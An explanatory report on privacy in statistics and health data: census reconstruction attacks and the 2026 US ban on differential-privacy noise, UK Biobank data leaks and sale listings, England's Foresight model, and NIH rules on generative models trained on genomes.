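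The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows now or finds out later, which is a major advantage over removing names or blurring dates.

### The 2020 noise and what it cost

For the 2020 census, the Bureau kept each state's total population exact and added noise to counts for smaller areas, down to individual blocks. It then adjusted the results to be non-negative whole numbers that were consistent with each other.

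The Bureau chose a total epsilon of 19.61 for the tables that states use to redraw voting districts, under a slightly looser definition that lets the limit fail with a tiny probability. Since e^19.61 is more than 300 million, the formula alone guarantees very little. Tests of the actual method are better evidence. Abowd and colleagues applied the settings for the main 2020 population tables to the 2010 responses and repeated the attack on the same 3.4 million people, and they also tried swapping more households.

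| Protection applied to the 2010 responses | Attack's success among people matched |
| --- | --- |
| Original 2010 method | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% of households | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50% of households | 77.9% |
| 2020 noise | 21.8% |

With the noise added, the attack did roughly as well as guessing. Swapping half of all households protected people less than the noise did and made most statistics far less accurate. Withholding risky figures under the 1980 census rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables needed for redistricting.

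The noise made detailed figures for small areas much less accurate. One measure is how many records rebuilt from the tables match a real response on sex, age band, race and ethnicity.

| Residents on the block | Original 2010 method | 2020 noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–9 | 74% | 8% |
| 10–49 | 93% | 18% |
| 100–249 | 92% | 39% |
| 1,000 or more | 92% | 76% |

This is a harsh test, because a record fails if any detail is wrong, and few users need all four details for a single block. On the blocks with only one solution, 6.5 million people differed from the most common race and ethnicity. The attack correctly identified the race and ethnicity of 3.6 million of them from the original tables, but of only about 350,000 after the Bureau added noise. The noise that protects minority residents also makes local statistics about them unreliable. An error of five people is 25% of a group of 20, but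 0.025% of a group of 20,000.

Ruggles and Van Riper cite research warning that the noise would distort COVID-19 rates and measures of health disparities. Abowd and colleagues cite other studies that found the 2020 data fit for redistricting, which combines many blocks. Both could be right, because the noise makes data on a small ethnic group in one neighbourhood much less accurate than data on a whole congressional district.

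### Lawsuits and the 2026 ban

In September 2025 a group of Florida Republicans sued over the 2020 census. Their *Plaintiffs motion for summary judgment* (2025) argued that differential privacy was illegal "sampling". They also objected to how the Census Bureau had filled gaps in its counts of group housing, such as college dormitories. They said the two methods together had deprived Florida of two House seats.

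The claim about differential privacy was weak because the state totals that determine House seats contain no noise, as census consultant Terri Ann Lowenthal says in Schneider's *Young Republicans challenge 2020 census results as part of wider GOP attack*. According to the *Intervenors’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Third Amended Complaint* (2026), the plaintiffs later shifted to a broader challenge to imputation, which means adding missing people by statistical inference.

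A three-judge federal court dismissed the case in February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late. It dismissed their new complaint in July because they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, according to the case summary *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. They appealed to the Supreme Court, but the University of South Florida College Republicans' *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026) covers only standing and time limits. The Department of Justice opposed the appeal in its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*. The appeal was still pending in late October 2026.

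Opponents of the noise had more success outside the courts. On 4 June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce banned noise in all new statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* traces the change to an allegation that Senator Jim Banks made against the Census Bureau in October 2025. Under the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), the two agencies are to prefer coarsening, such as rounding or wider age ranges, and to withhold figures only as a last resort. Because the policy is a departmental order and not a statute, a later secretary could reverse it.

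The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data. Published 2020 figures will not change. The Bureau plans to release a trial dataset for the 2030 census in mid-2027. It presents the order as a response to concerns that noise made its statistics less accurate and less trusted. These concerns have some merit, since readers can see that a table is coarse but can't tell which noisy counts are wrong.

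However, each total in a coarse table is still an equation relating the values it combines. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, gives an example, shown here with invented numbers. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To hide individual firms, the government publishes only combined totals of employees. The two North Bend firms have 17 employees, and the two bottling companies have 13. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company, the only publicly owned firms, have 20.

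Both of the first two totals include the North Bend bottling company, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The North Bend brewery therefore has four more employees than the South Bend bottling company. Since those two firms have 20 employees together, the brewery must have 12 and the South Bend bottling company 8.

Dwork, a pioneer of differential privacy, expects the ban to bring less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. That seems right, because without noise the main way to prevent such calculations is to publish fewer or much broader totals. According to Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026), Bureau leaders said in August that they were not discontinuing any products. But Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that officials conceded they would no longer be able to publish some data.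 The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warns that figures on race and ethnicity are among those at risk.

### Trained models are summaries too

A trained AI model is also a summary of many records. *Anonymization* describes how researchers extended reconstruction attacks to linear and logistic regression, which are simple kinds of trained model. The attacker in that work already knew everything in the records except one sensitive fact, which is a strong assumption. Large neural networks don't yield equations as simple as those from census tables, but they can still expose individual records they have memorised.

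To limit this, developers can apply differential privacy while they train a model:

1. The training software takes a batch of records and calculates how each one would change the model's parameters.
2. It shrinks any change above a fixed limit, so that no single record has a large effect.
3. It adds the changes together, adds random noise, and updates the parameters.
4. It repeats this for many batches while keeping track of the total epsilon.

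The same inequality applies as for the census, but the published output is now the model itself, so the limit still holds if an agency releases open weights and outsiders study or retrain them. If one patient has many records, the developer has to limit that patient's total effect on the model, not just the effect of each record. Without this kind of training, an agency has to rely more on testing the finished model for leaks, which is important for health models such as England's Foresight.

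The drawbacks are also similar. Noise hides rare patterns more than common ones, so a medical model may become less accurate for rare diseases and small ethnic groups. The label "differentially private" means little without the value of epsilon, because a developer can choose an epsilon so large that it guarantees almost no privacy.

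## UK Biobank: what happens when approved users leak data

Controlled access is the usual alternative to open release for detailed health records. UK Biobank, a large British health study, has relied on it since 2012, but approved researchers have accidentally put participants' records on public websites. In April 2026, sellers offered such records on a Chinese shopping site. The case shows how far vetting and contracts protect people, and what can go wrong when a secure research environment lacks output checking.

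### What UK Biobank holds and who can use it

UK Biobank recruited 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health and habits, gave biological samples, and agreed to let the study follow them through their medical records. It has since added genome sequences and brain scans. The minister Ian Murray called it a charity "independent of Government" in a Commons statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 23rd April 2026* (2026). But it depends heavily on public money, with main funders that include the Medical Research Council and the National Institute for Health and Care Research, and on medical records supplied by public health bodies.

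More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used UK Biobank data and contributed to over 18,000 papers, according to Rocher and Morley's *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*. The volunteers consented to universities and companies anywhere using their data for health research in the public interest.

UK Biobank itself decides who gets access to its data, under a general ethics approval described in the Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns over UK Biobank data*. It looks for a track record in health research, checks researchers' backgrounds and screens them against sanctions lists. Each institution signs a contract, usually for three years, that forbids it to sell or pass on the data and requires it to delete any copies when the contract ends. Before sharing the data, UK Biobank removes names, addresses, exact birth dates and rare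 occupations, and blurs the faces in brain scans.

### From downloads to a platform

At first, approved researchers downloaded the data to their own computers. In 2020, UK Biobank began building a secure research environment, the Research Analysis Platform, mainly because the genome sequences were too large to send out. Researchers could still download other data until 2024.

| Period | How researchers used the data | Main protection against leaks |
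| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–2021 | Downloaded it | The contract |
| 2021–2024 | Downloaded it or used the platform; genome sequences on the platform only | The contract, and a block on downloading sequences |
| Mid-2024 to April 2026 | Used the platform, with some exemptions | The contract, and a block on downloading any file that UK Biobank supplied |

The 2024 block had a large gap because the platform let researchers download files they had made themselves, so that they could take out results such as averages and charts. Someone could copy participants' records into a new file, change it slightly and download it as if it were a result. Training and the contract forbade this, but nobody inspected the files.

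Output checking is meant to close this gap. A checker would release a table of average blood pressure by age group, but should stop a file that gives a risk score for each participant, because it has one row per person even though the scores may be the researcher's own work. A checker should also look for small counts, which UK Biobank advises researchers to round or suppress in published results.

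UK Biobank said it followed the Five Safes, a widely used British framework that covers safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. In practice, its check for safe outputs was a review of researchers' publications, which could not stop a file from leaving the platform. *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, had criticised the apparent lack of output checking a month before the sale listings came to light. It also complained that nobody independent had assessed the platform against the Five Safes.

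Cost was one reason for the delay. UK Biobank estimated that manual checks would need more than 80 full-time staff, so it planned an automated system. The government and NHS England, which runs England's health service, had already insisted on output checking before researchers could use family doctors' (GP) records on the platform. Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) reports that the government approved the use of those records in February 2026. Hospital diagnoses, which can be just as sensitive, were already on the platform without this protection.

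### Accidental uploads

Many scientific journals ask researchers to publish the code behind their results. Researchers usually put it on a code-sharing site such as GitHub, and some have uploaded participants' data with it. UK Biobank's chief executive told participants that the organisation first found such a case in 2022 and had the data removed immediately (Collins, 2026).

Rocher and Morley cite a March 2026 Guardian investigation, which found that UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices. By April, Luc Rocher had counted 198 exposures. One file held millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 participants.

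An upload of this kind makes controlled-access data public. UK Biobank now trains researchers in data security, requires them to check their code with a special tool before publishing it, and searches code-sharing sites every day.

Moving researchers to the platform should help more, because people without a local copy have much less to upload by mistake. But in April 2026 about 1,200 projects with downloaded data were still running, and the last were due to end a year later. About 700 institutions had also not confirmed that they had deleted their data after their contracts ended. Confirmation doesn't prove deletion, so UK Biobank's oversight committee has recommended audits.

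### Finding one volunteer

The Guardian also tested whether someone could find a person in the leaked data. With a volunteer's consent, reporters searched for her by her month and year of birth and one operation, and found what appeared to be her record.

Collins replied that this was "not a failure of our approach to data confidentiality", because she had chosen to share the information. But friends, relatives and colleagues often know such facts anyway. Australia's Medicare release had the same weakness.

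A birth month and the month of one operation can be enough to single out a person in a leaked file. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, so their births span about 30 years, or 360 months. In a file of 400,000 people, roughly 1,100 share each birth month. If one in a hundred of them had a particular operation over a ten-year period, that leaves about 11 people. If their operations were spread evenly over the 120 months, someone who knew a participant's birth month and the month of their operation would have about a 92% chance of finding only one match.

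The test was still easier than many real attacks would be, because the reporters knew that the volunteer was in the study. Only about 2% of Britons of that age joined, so a match to a stranger could easily be a coincidence, as with the Medicare sample. But relatives and colleagues may know that someone took part. One successful test isn't enough to estimate what share of participants someone could find this way.

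### The April 2026 sale listings

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, warned UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff looked through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records. UK Biobank (2026) described what it learned about those three listings in its June oversight report.

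| Listing | What the seller offered or showed | Where UK Biobank traced it | Explanation from the institution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tables covering all 500,000 participants, including diagnoses | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate outside the project used a colleague's login |
| 2 | Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of records | Screenshot: a Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital project. Dataset: a Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital project | None that accounts for the screenshot |
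| 3 | Few details; a sample contained some health outcomes | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's account |

UK Biobank believes in each case someone altered the tables on the platform, exported them and advertised them. Approving individual researchers gave little protection, because at least two of the people involved used somebody else's account.

The participant code numbers in a screenshot were enough to trace the second listing to a project, which suggests that each project receives different numbers. Numbering participants differently for each project helps identify the source of a leak, but only after somebody has noticed the leak. UK Biobank's monitoring had missed all three listings, and an independent expert who reviewed the incident thought UK Biobank might never have learned of them without the tip-off.

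UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. This is plausible, since Alibaba removed the listings within days, but the evidence is weak. The report relies heavily on the institutions' accounts, which UK Biobank could not independently verify. A firm working for UK Biobank obtained a sample of real participant data linked to the third listing, and the lead researcher in Beijing appears to have obtained a dataset while investigating the second. So at least some sellers could supply what they advertised, and any earlier buyers would have had little reason to come forward.

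In June, medConfidential (2026) went much further and said the data "has all leaked". That could be true of the main health tables, given the first listing and the number of old downloads. It is much less likely for the full genome sequences, which take up petabytes (millions of gigabytes) and which researchers could never download directly.

### Closing the platform, and the slow return

UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April and stopped all analyses in progress. It emailed 28,582 researchers, telling them to expect access again in early May. Some soon reported that the shutdown threatened thesis deadlines and funded projects.

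Of the oversight committee's nine recommendations, the most important for preventing another leak are output checking, removal of old downloads, and a dedicated security team that looks for misuse. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre considered ending participant-level downloads the most important change, because the old arrangement had depended on trust.

*UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026) announced a phased return from September. Researchers would at first be unable to download anything. Staff would begin checking a limited number of results by hand later in the year, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. The oversight report's detailed timetable is slower, with the automated checker due between April and June 2027.

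The platform had still not reopened by the end of September. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* required outside experts to judge the platform secure and the public bodies that supply health records to be satisfied. Each institution also had to show that it had deleted data from finished projects. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security firm had cleared the platform, but that the government and the health data bodies had yet to give their approval. On 13 November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the platform had yet to reopen.

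The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a briefing for 16 December on the "staged reopening". This suggests that by early December researchers had begun to return or were about to, but it doesn't show which. Either way, normal service had not resumed.

The long closure weakens the argument that output checking was too expensive. Eighty staff would have cost a lot, but the closure cut off thousands of researchers for more than six months. A smaller team could also have limited how many files left the platform each week, as UK Biobank now plans to do.

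Output checking should make it much harder to take out the whole dataset, but a user could still photograph the screen or hide records in a file that looks like ordinary results. The oversight report is therefore too confident when it says that checking should make a repeat of the incident impossible. Trained AI models are also difficult to check. The committee warns that a model might reproduce participants' records when prompted, and a checker can't see this by looking through the model's parameters. England's Foresight model raises the same problem.

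### Has anyone been identified?

In March, Collins told participants that there was "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified" in 14 years, and that there had been no hack or data breach of UK Biobank. In June, he apologised "unreservedly" for the sale listings and the concern they had caused (Collins, 2026).

Rocher and Morley object that the lack of known cases is weak evidence that identification is impossible, since health records are so often unique. They also cite guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, under which data counts as personal if someone could re-identify people in it using public resources and ordinary investigative techniques. They think UK Biobank played down the leaks when it should have investigated them openly.

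They have the better argument about risk. The oversight report expresses Collins's point as a rate of less than 1 in 500,000 over 14 years, but this counts only the cases UK Biobank knows about. Nobody has tested the rate by trying to identify all 500,000 people. The committee itself found "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" in research on the subject, and proposed a joint study with other health projects that would account for newer AI models.

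Collins is right that UK Biobank never gave researchers a list of names and that no participant is known to have been harmed by the leaks. Both facts make the leaks less serious, but they don't justify Collins telling participants in March that there was no "cause for any concern".

### What leaks do to trust

Rocher and Morley's larger worry is that patients will stop sharing their data. Their main example is care.data, a plan for a central database of GP records in England. It collapsed in 2016 after privacy concerns led 1.5 million people to opt out of uses beyond their own care. A similar programme was delayed in 2021, when opt-outs almost doubled in a month. Now 5.58% of England's population, or more than three million people, have opted out.

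UK Biobank's volunteers reacted much less strongly. By 22 May, 276 of the roughly 425,000 people the study could contact had asked to withdraw. About one in 2,700 (158 people) had confirmed their withdrawal, and another 109 were still undecided. Earlier news stories about Chinese researchers' use of the data had led to 166 withdrawals, so permitted access had upset participants about as much as the attempted sale.

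UK Biobank's volunteers chose to join a research study, whereas care.data would have included patients unless they objected. The volunteers' low withdrawal rate is therefore weak evidence about how the wider public would react to a leak from a national database. It also doesn't show how many people would now decline to join a new study.

A national opt-out rate of 5.58% would do little damage to most research if people opted out at random. But Rocher and Morley note that minority ethnic groups are among the least willing to share their data. If a group makes up 2% of the population and 30% of its members opt out, this adds only 0.6 percentage points to the national rate, but AI models trained on the remaining data may work less well for that group.

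How an organisation handles a leak also affects trust. The oversight report found that participants were most dissatisfied with the timing of the news, because many heard about the listings from the media first. UK Biobank started emailing people five days after the minister's statement and did not send the last letters until 7 May. It has since promised to arrange a way to contact everyone on the same day.

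### Should access depend on nationality?

All three listings led back to Chinese hospitals, which strengthened existing calls to restrict Chinese access. Rocher and Morley report that intelligence officials had raised concerns in 2025, after one in five successful applications came from China. UK Biobank had encouraged applications from China, including at a 2019 meeting in Beijing. In Parliament, the opposition called on the government to help vet research institutions, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026).

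The United States has gone further. In April 2025 its National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran and other "countries of concern" from its controlled-access data repositories.

There is a reasonable case for such limits. UK Biobank, a British charity, can do little to punish someone at a foreign hospital beyond ending the hospital's access, as it did after the listings. A foreign government might also compel a researcher to hand over data.

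However, the listings don't show that researchers in China leak data more often than others. UK Biobank found the listings by searching a Chinese marketplace, where one would expect to find Chinese sellers. The person who raised the alarm was probably also a researcher in China, and a ban on Chinese institutions might have removed the people in a position to notice the leak.

A ban would also exclude many honest scientists and depart from the volunteers' consent, which allowed researchers around the world to use their data. Researchers in permitted countries could still upload data by accident, and anyone in a banned country could then download it. A ban also wouldn't prevent misuse within permitted countries. In 2024, for example, members of a group promoting racist pseudoscience were filmed claiming to have obtained UK Biobank data.

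The Department of Health and Social Care's July 2026 guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, concentrates on how institutions control access. It sets expectations for making human genomic data available to approved users and, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), focuses on the Five Safes.

Output checking seems a better place to start than nationality limits. It would probably have stopped the exports behind these listings while allowing legitimate Chinese research to continue, and it would also catch the same kind of export by a user in any other country. Nationality limits may still be justified for data that a hostile government could exploit.

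## England's Foresight model and the United States rule on models trained on genomes

UK Biobank's planned output checks should stop someone exporting a file of patients' records, but they offer less protection when the export is a trained AI model. NHS England let researchers train such a model, called Foresight, on the records of 57 million people, then paused the project in June 2025 after family doctors (GPs) objected. Earlier that year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had restricted the sharing of models trained on human genomes from its controlled-access collections. Neither body was responding to a known leak. Both cases concern generative models, which produce new sequences of data, as ChatGPT does with text.

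### How a model can give away its training records

A model like Foresight takes the events in a patient's medical history and assigns a probability to every possible next event. During training, software adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the event that happened next. Most of what the model learns is general, such as that people with diabetes often take metformin. But if a patient's history is very unusual, the parameters may come to fit that one history. This is called memorisation, and someone who enters the first part of the history may then get the rest.

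To test for memorisation, researchers can give the model the start of many training records and count how often it continues them correctly. This count overstates memorisation, because a good model will also predict correctly for patients it never saw. Suppose it gets the next diagnosis right for 30% of patients in the training data and 28% of similar patients whose records the researchers held back. Memorisation then accounts for only about two percentage points, though these cases could be concentrated among a few people with rare conditions.

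Researchers can also add invented patients to the training data, each with a random sequence of events, and check whether the trained model assigns those sequences a higher probability than other random ones. No medical pattern would explain the difference, so it has to come from memorisation.

Membership inference is a test of whether a given person's record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, or part of it, and measures how well the model predicts it. A simple score is

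score = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n events that really happened. A low score means the model predicted the record well, which suggests it trained on it. Ordinary histories get low scores anyway, so a stronger test compares the score with those from similar models trained without that person.

The result means little without the rate of false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 patients were in the training data, and a test flags 10% of them along with 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 100 patients correctly and 99 wrongly, so about half its flags are right. If it flags 1% of everyone else instead, it flags 990 patients wrongly, and fewer than one flag in ten is right.

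The harm also depends on what a person's presence in the training data reveals. Foresight's training data covered nearly everyone in England, so an attacker would learn almost nothing from finding out that a particular person was in it. But if a model were trained only on the genomes of people with one disease, a person's presence in the data would reveal their diagnosis. An attacker would need some of the person's genetic data to check whether they were included, which would be harder for a stranger than for a genetic testing company.

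In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a record and uses the model to guess a missing fact, such as an HIV diagnosis. As with the census attack, the fair comparison is with a guess made without the person's own data. If the model gives the hidden diagnosis a 60% probability, and an otherwise identical model trained without that patient gives it 55%, nearly all of the inference comes from general medical knowledge. If the second model gives it 4%, the patient's own record has leaked. A guess based on general knowledge can still hurt someone, but leaving that person out of the training data would not have prevented it.

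There is little public evidence on how much either kind of model leaks. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) lists memorisation and membership inference as risks, but gives no measured rate for a model trained on genomes. It cites five publications from 2022 to 2024, three on language models and two on privacy methods in medicine. One of them, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, is about extracting training data at scale from language models, including commercial ones. Such work makes leakage a serious possibility for medical models too, but the rate could be quite different for models trained on coded medical events or DNA.

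There seem to be no published results for Foresight. The campaign group medConfidential complained to the data protection regulator that the researchers had not assessed how they would prove the model held no personal data (medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025)).

### Training on a nation's medical histories

Researchers at King's College London and University College London developed Foresight and first tried it on records from two NHS hospital trusts. The national version is based on Llama 2, a language model whose weights Meta had published. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the national model's training data contained more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. That is an average of about 175 events per person.

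The researchers wanted to predict events such as heart attacks, hospital stays and new diagnoses early enough for the health service to prevent some of them. *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (King's College London, 2025) explains that smaller datasets often leave out minority groups and people with rare diseases, which was a good reason to use the whole population. A model is also most likely to memorise these patients' records, because the training data contains few similar ones.

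Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model, which both stayed inside NHS England's secure research environment. One of the lead researchers called the data "broad but shallow", since it had no doctors' notes, blood tests or scans. The team hoped to add these later, which could improve the predictions but would make any leak more serious.

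The potential benefit to patients is hard to estimate. King's College London said the researchers were testing predictions against real outcomes, but two months after the announcement medConfidential could find no academic paper on the national model.

### What the doctors objected to

The GP records in Foresight came from a collection the health service had set up for Covid-19 research. A joint IT committee of the two main doctors' bodies, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners, said nobody had told it that researchers were using these records to train an AI model. It asked NHS England to pause the work as a precaution and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator.

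The complaint was about purpose and process. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, wanted "to be sure data isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). David Wrigley of the BMA said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes, and he wanted its assurances in writing (Pulse, *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*). Neither alleged that patient data had leaked.

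NHS England replied that a group representing GPs had reviewed the data sharing agreement, and that staff checked all results before they left the environment (Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025)). Both sides could be right about the review. Minutes quoted by medConfidential show that the GPs' group discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, before the Foresight project began in 2023. The agreement covered a broad programme of research on Covid and heart disease. Health Data Research UK, the charity that ran the programme, had its own board to approve individual projects, and medConfidential found no sign that NHS England's usual advisers had seen Foresight.

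The researchers could argue that they had kept to the original purpose, because Foresight was restricted to Covid-related research. But a doctor who agreed in 2020 to share records for urgent studies of a new virus may not have expected researchers to use them to train a model that predicts almost any illness. Even medConfidential, a harsh critic of the project, thinks researchers could have done it safely under the agreed procedures.

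NHS England's response went beyond Foresight. In June, its independent advisers, the Advisory Group on Data (2025), recorded that no new projects could start under the agreement and that NHS England would send the group the projects already under review. According to medConfidential, the advisers did not support most of those projects. This suggests that the programme's general process for approving research was weak, and that people noticed because of the AI model.

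Foresight may never have resumed. In July 2026, NHS England's case study still described it as "currently paused", but the page was last edited a year earlier, so it is weak evidence of what had happened since. The review by NHS England's data protection officer does not seem to have led to a public report. The regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model when someone requested it, according to ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

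GPs could press for the pause because they are legally responsible for their patients' records. They may have less influence over the next such project, because a health minister said in March 2026 that the government would move towards national and regional decisions on access to NHS data (Parallel Parliament's *General Practitioners* (2026)). The change could prevent confusion like that around Foresight, but it would also weaken an outside check that worked.

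### Why opting out is harder after training

Patients in England can tell their GP practice not to share their records for purposes beyond their own care, and can separately register a national opt-out. According to medConfidential, the pandemic collection left out people who had opted out through their practice, but NHS England did not apply the national opt-out, under a pandemic exception. Foresight's training data may therefore have included records from many of the more than three million people with a national opt-out. The exception was reasonable for emergency research but is harder to defend for a model that researchers began building in 2023.

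If a patient opts out after training, NHS England can delete their records from the source data, but the model's parameters will still reflect those records. The only sure way to remove their influence is to retrain the model without them, which is too expensive to do for each request. An organisation could instead retrain once a year, leaving out everyone who had opted out since the last version.

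Developers can reduce the retraining by dividing patients into, say, 20 groups, training a separate model on each group and averaging the models' predictions. Deleting one patient's data then requires retraining only one small model. This helps less when many patients opt out. If 100 opt out in a month, the chance that none of them belongs to a particular group is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so nearly every model would need retraining. Each small model is also trained on only a twentieth of the patients with a rare disease, which defeats much of the purpose of using national data.

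Other methods adjust the finished model to reduce one person's influence on it. Researchers can check the result with membership inference, but a test that finds nothing may be too weak to detect any remaining influence.

All of these remedies work only if the organisation controls every copy. As far as medConfidential knew in July 2025, Foresight was in a locked folder inside the secure environment, so NHS England could still retrain or delete it. If anyone had published the weights, later opt-outs would not have affected the copies.

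### The American rule

NIH lets approved researchers use human genomes from its controlled-access collections if they sign an agreement not to share the data or its "derivatives". In March 2025, NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* expanded "derivatives" to include generative models and their parameters.

| What a researcher wants to do | Does the rule allow it? |
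| --- | --- |
| Train a generative model on the genomes | Yes, if NIH has approved that use |
| Share the model with a collaborator | Only if the collaborator is also an approved user |
| Publish the weights | No |
| Keep the model after the project closes | No, but NIH may renew the project |
| Enter the data into a public AI tool | No |

One sentence in the notice seems to treat training itself as a breach of the agreement, but a later paragraph allows approved users to continue developing models. That paragraph is more specific, so it's presumably what NIH meant.

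The rule applies to every generative model trained on this data, however little the model leaks. Developers who train with differential privacy, which lowers accuracy, are no freer to share their models than those who take no precautions. The notice doesn't mention simpler models that predict a single outcome, although these can also reveal facts about the people in their training data.

In May 2025 NIH described the restrictions as a pause and asked the public how researchers could limit leakage and still share their models. The consultation closed in July, and NIH has since published the responses in its *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*.

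In December, NIH (2025) proposed a much broader policy on controlled access, but the draft did not mention generative models. It would require controlled access for genomes, individual health records, detailed protein and RNA data, images of the face or head, and several other kinds of human data. Researchers could release such data openly only if a law or treaty provided for it, or if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low. A website that only asked users to register would not count as controlled access.

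NIH stopped taking comments on the draft on 18 March 2026 and published its *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) in April. It does not appear to have issued a final policy since then, or the guidance on models that it promised in 2025, so the temporary rule seems to have stayed in force for well over a year.

The amount of data at stake has since grown. In June 2026, NIH (2026) announced a new release from All of Us, a research programme that collects genetic and medical data from volunteers across the United States. The release covers more than 747,000 people and includes over 535,000 whole genomes, linked to almost 482,000 electronic health records. The announcement doesn't discuss generative models, so it doesn't confirm how the rule applies to All of Us. But this is the kind of data the rule is meant to protect, and the size of the collection makes it attractive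 for training models.

### What the rule costs researchers

The rule makes it harder to check published results. Suppose a university trains a model that predicts the effects of genetic mutations, publishes a paper and closes the project. Another laboratory then finds a surprising error rate and wants to explain it. The university has had to delete the model, so the laboratory must apply for the same genomes, pay for the computing and train its own. Training involves random choices, so the new model won't be identical, and a different result may not show whether the original was wrong.

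Laboratories that want to build on the model also lose the cheaper option of adapting it, which matters most to small research groups.

The comments on the December draft give some idea of these drawbacks, although they concern the wider policy rather than the model rule. AMIA, an association for specialists in medical data and computing, urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments and warned that rigid security standards could burden institutions with fewer resources (AMIA (2026)). FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, doubted whether NIH's repositories had room for all the data that would need controlled access (FASEB (2026)). Neither opposed protecting participants, and CASC (2026), which represents academic computing centres, strongly supported NIH's aim of making its protections clearer and more consistent.

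NIH has not shown how often genomic models leak their training data, and its critics have not shown how many projects the rule has stopped or delayed. Without that evidence, the ban on publishing weights is easier to defend than the duty to delete models, because NIH can lift the ban later but can't recall published copies. Leaking a genome is also unusually harmful, because a person can't change it and shares much of it with relatives.

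Deletion protects participants much less. If NIH kept the finished model in its own repository with the genomes, the model would add hardly any risk, because approved users who can already read the records would learn little more about participants from it. Other approved teams could also check the model. NIH could reasonably require researchers to deposit a copy in the repository and delete their own. UK Biobank's difficulty in confirming that institutions had deleted old data is a reason to prefer this approach.

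### Ways to use a model without publishing its weights

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals from any one person's record. NIH might eventually be able to publish models trained with it, though they would probably be less accurate for rare diseases. For genomes, the protection is weaker if a person's parents and siblings are also in the data, because relatives share DNA.

With query-only access, the agency runs the model on its own computers and users send it questions, so the agency doesn't have to release the parameters. NIH already supports something similar with imputation servers, which use a reference collection of genomes to fill in parts of a person's DNA that a cheaper test did not measure. A researcher uploads the incomplete data to a secure server, which returns encrypted results and deletes the data after seven days. NIH doesn't currently let approved users build their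 own servers from controlled genomes. In the December draft, NIH asked whether to allow this if the servers are secure, resist known attacks, and are federally funded or operated.

An attacker can still try membership inference through a query service, particularly one that returns exact probabilities. Adding random errors to the answers gives limited protection, because someone who asked the same question 100 times and averaged the results would remove about nine-tenths of the error. It is safer to give the same answer to a repeated question, return only the most likely outcomes, limit the number of queries and record who sent them. The operator can also correct the model, retrain it after opt-outs or shut it down, none of which is possible with published weights. But researchers who can only send queries can't inspect the parameters or adapt the model to their own patients.

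Approved researchers have more freedom when the model is kept inside a secure research environment, because they can examine and retrain it there. All of Us, whose users work on a cloud platform, shows that such a setting can support a lot of research. Nearly 23,000 researchers have produced more than 1,400 papers from its data. Registered researchers get free access, so small universities can use it too, though training a large model would need far more computing power than most studies do.

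Foresight also had this arrangement, which worked well for research but was less suited to treating patients, because a hospital can't use a model that never leaves a research platform. According to its entry in HDR UK's register, the project aims to share the work securely with approved researchers, the NHS and the government. If Foresight resumes and its predictions prove useful, a query service for hospitals would be a better next step than sending them the weights. NHS England would first have to test the model for leaks and get GPs and the public to agree that records collected for Covid research may serve this wider purpose.

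## Pathogen data: a proposal to restrict what could help make biological weapons

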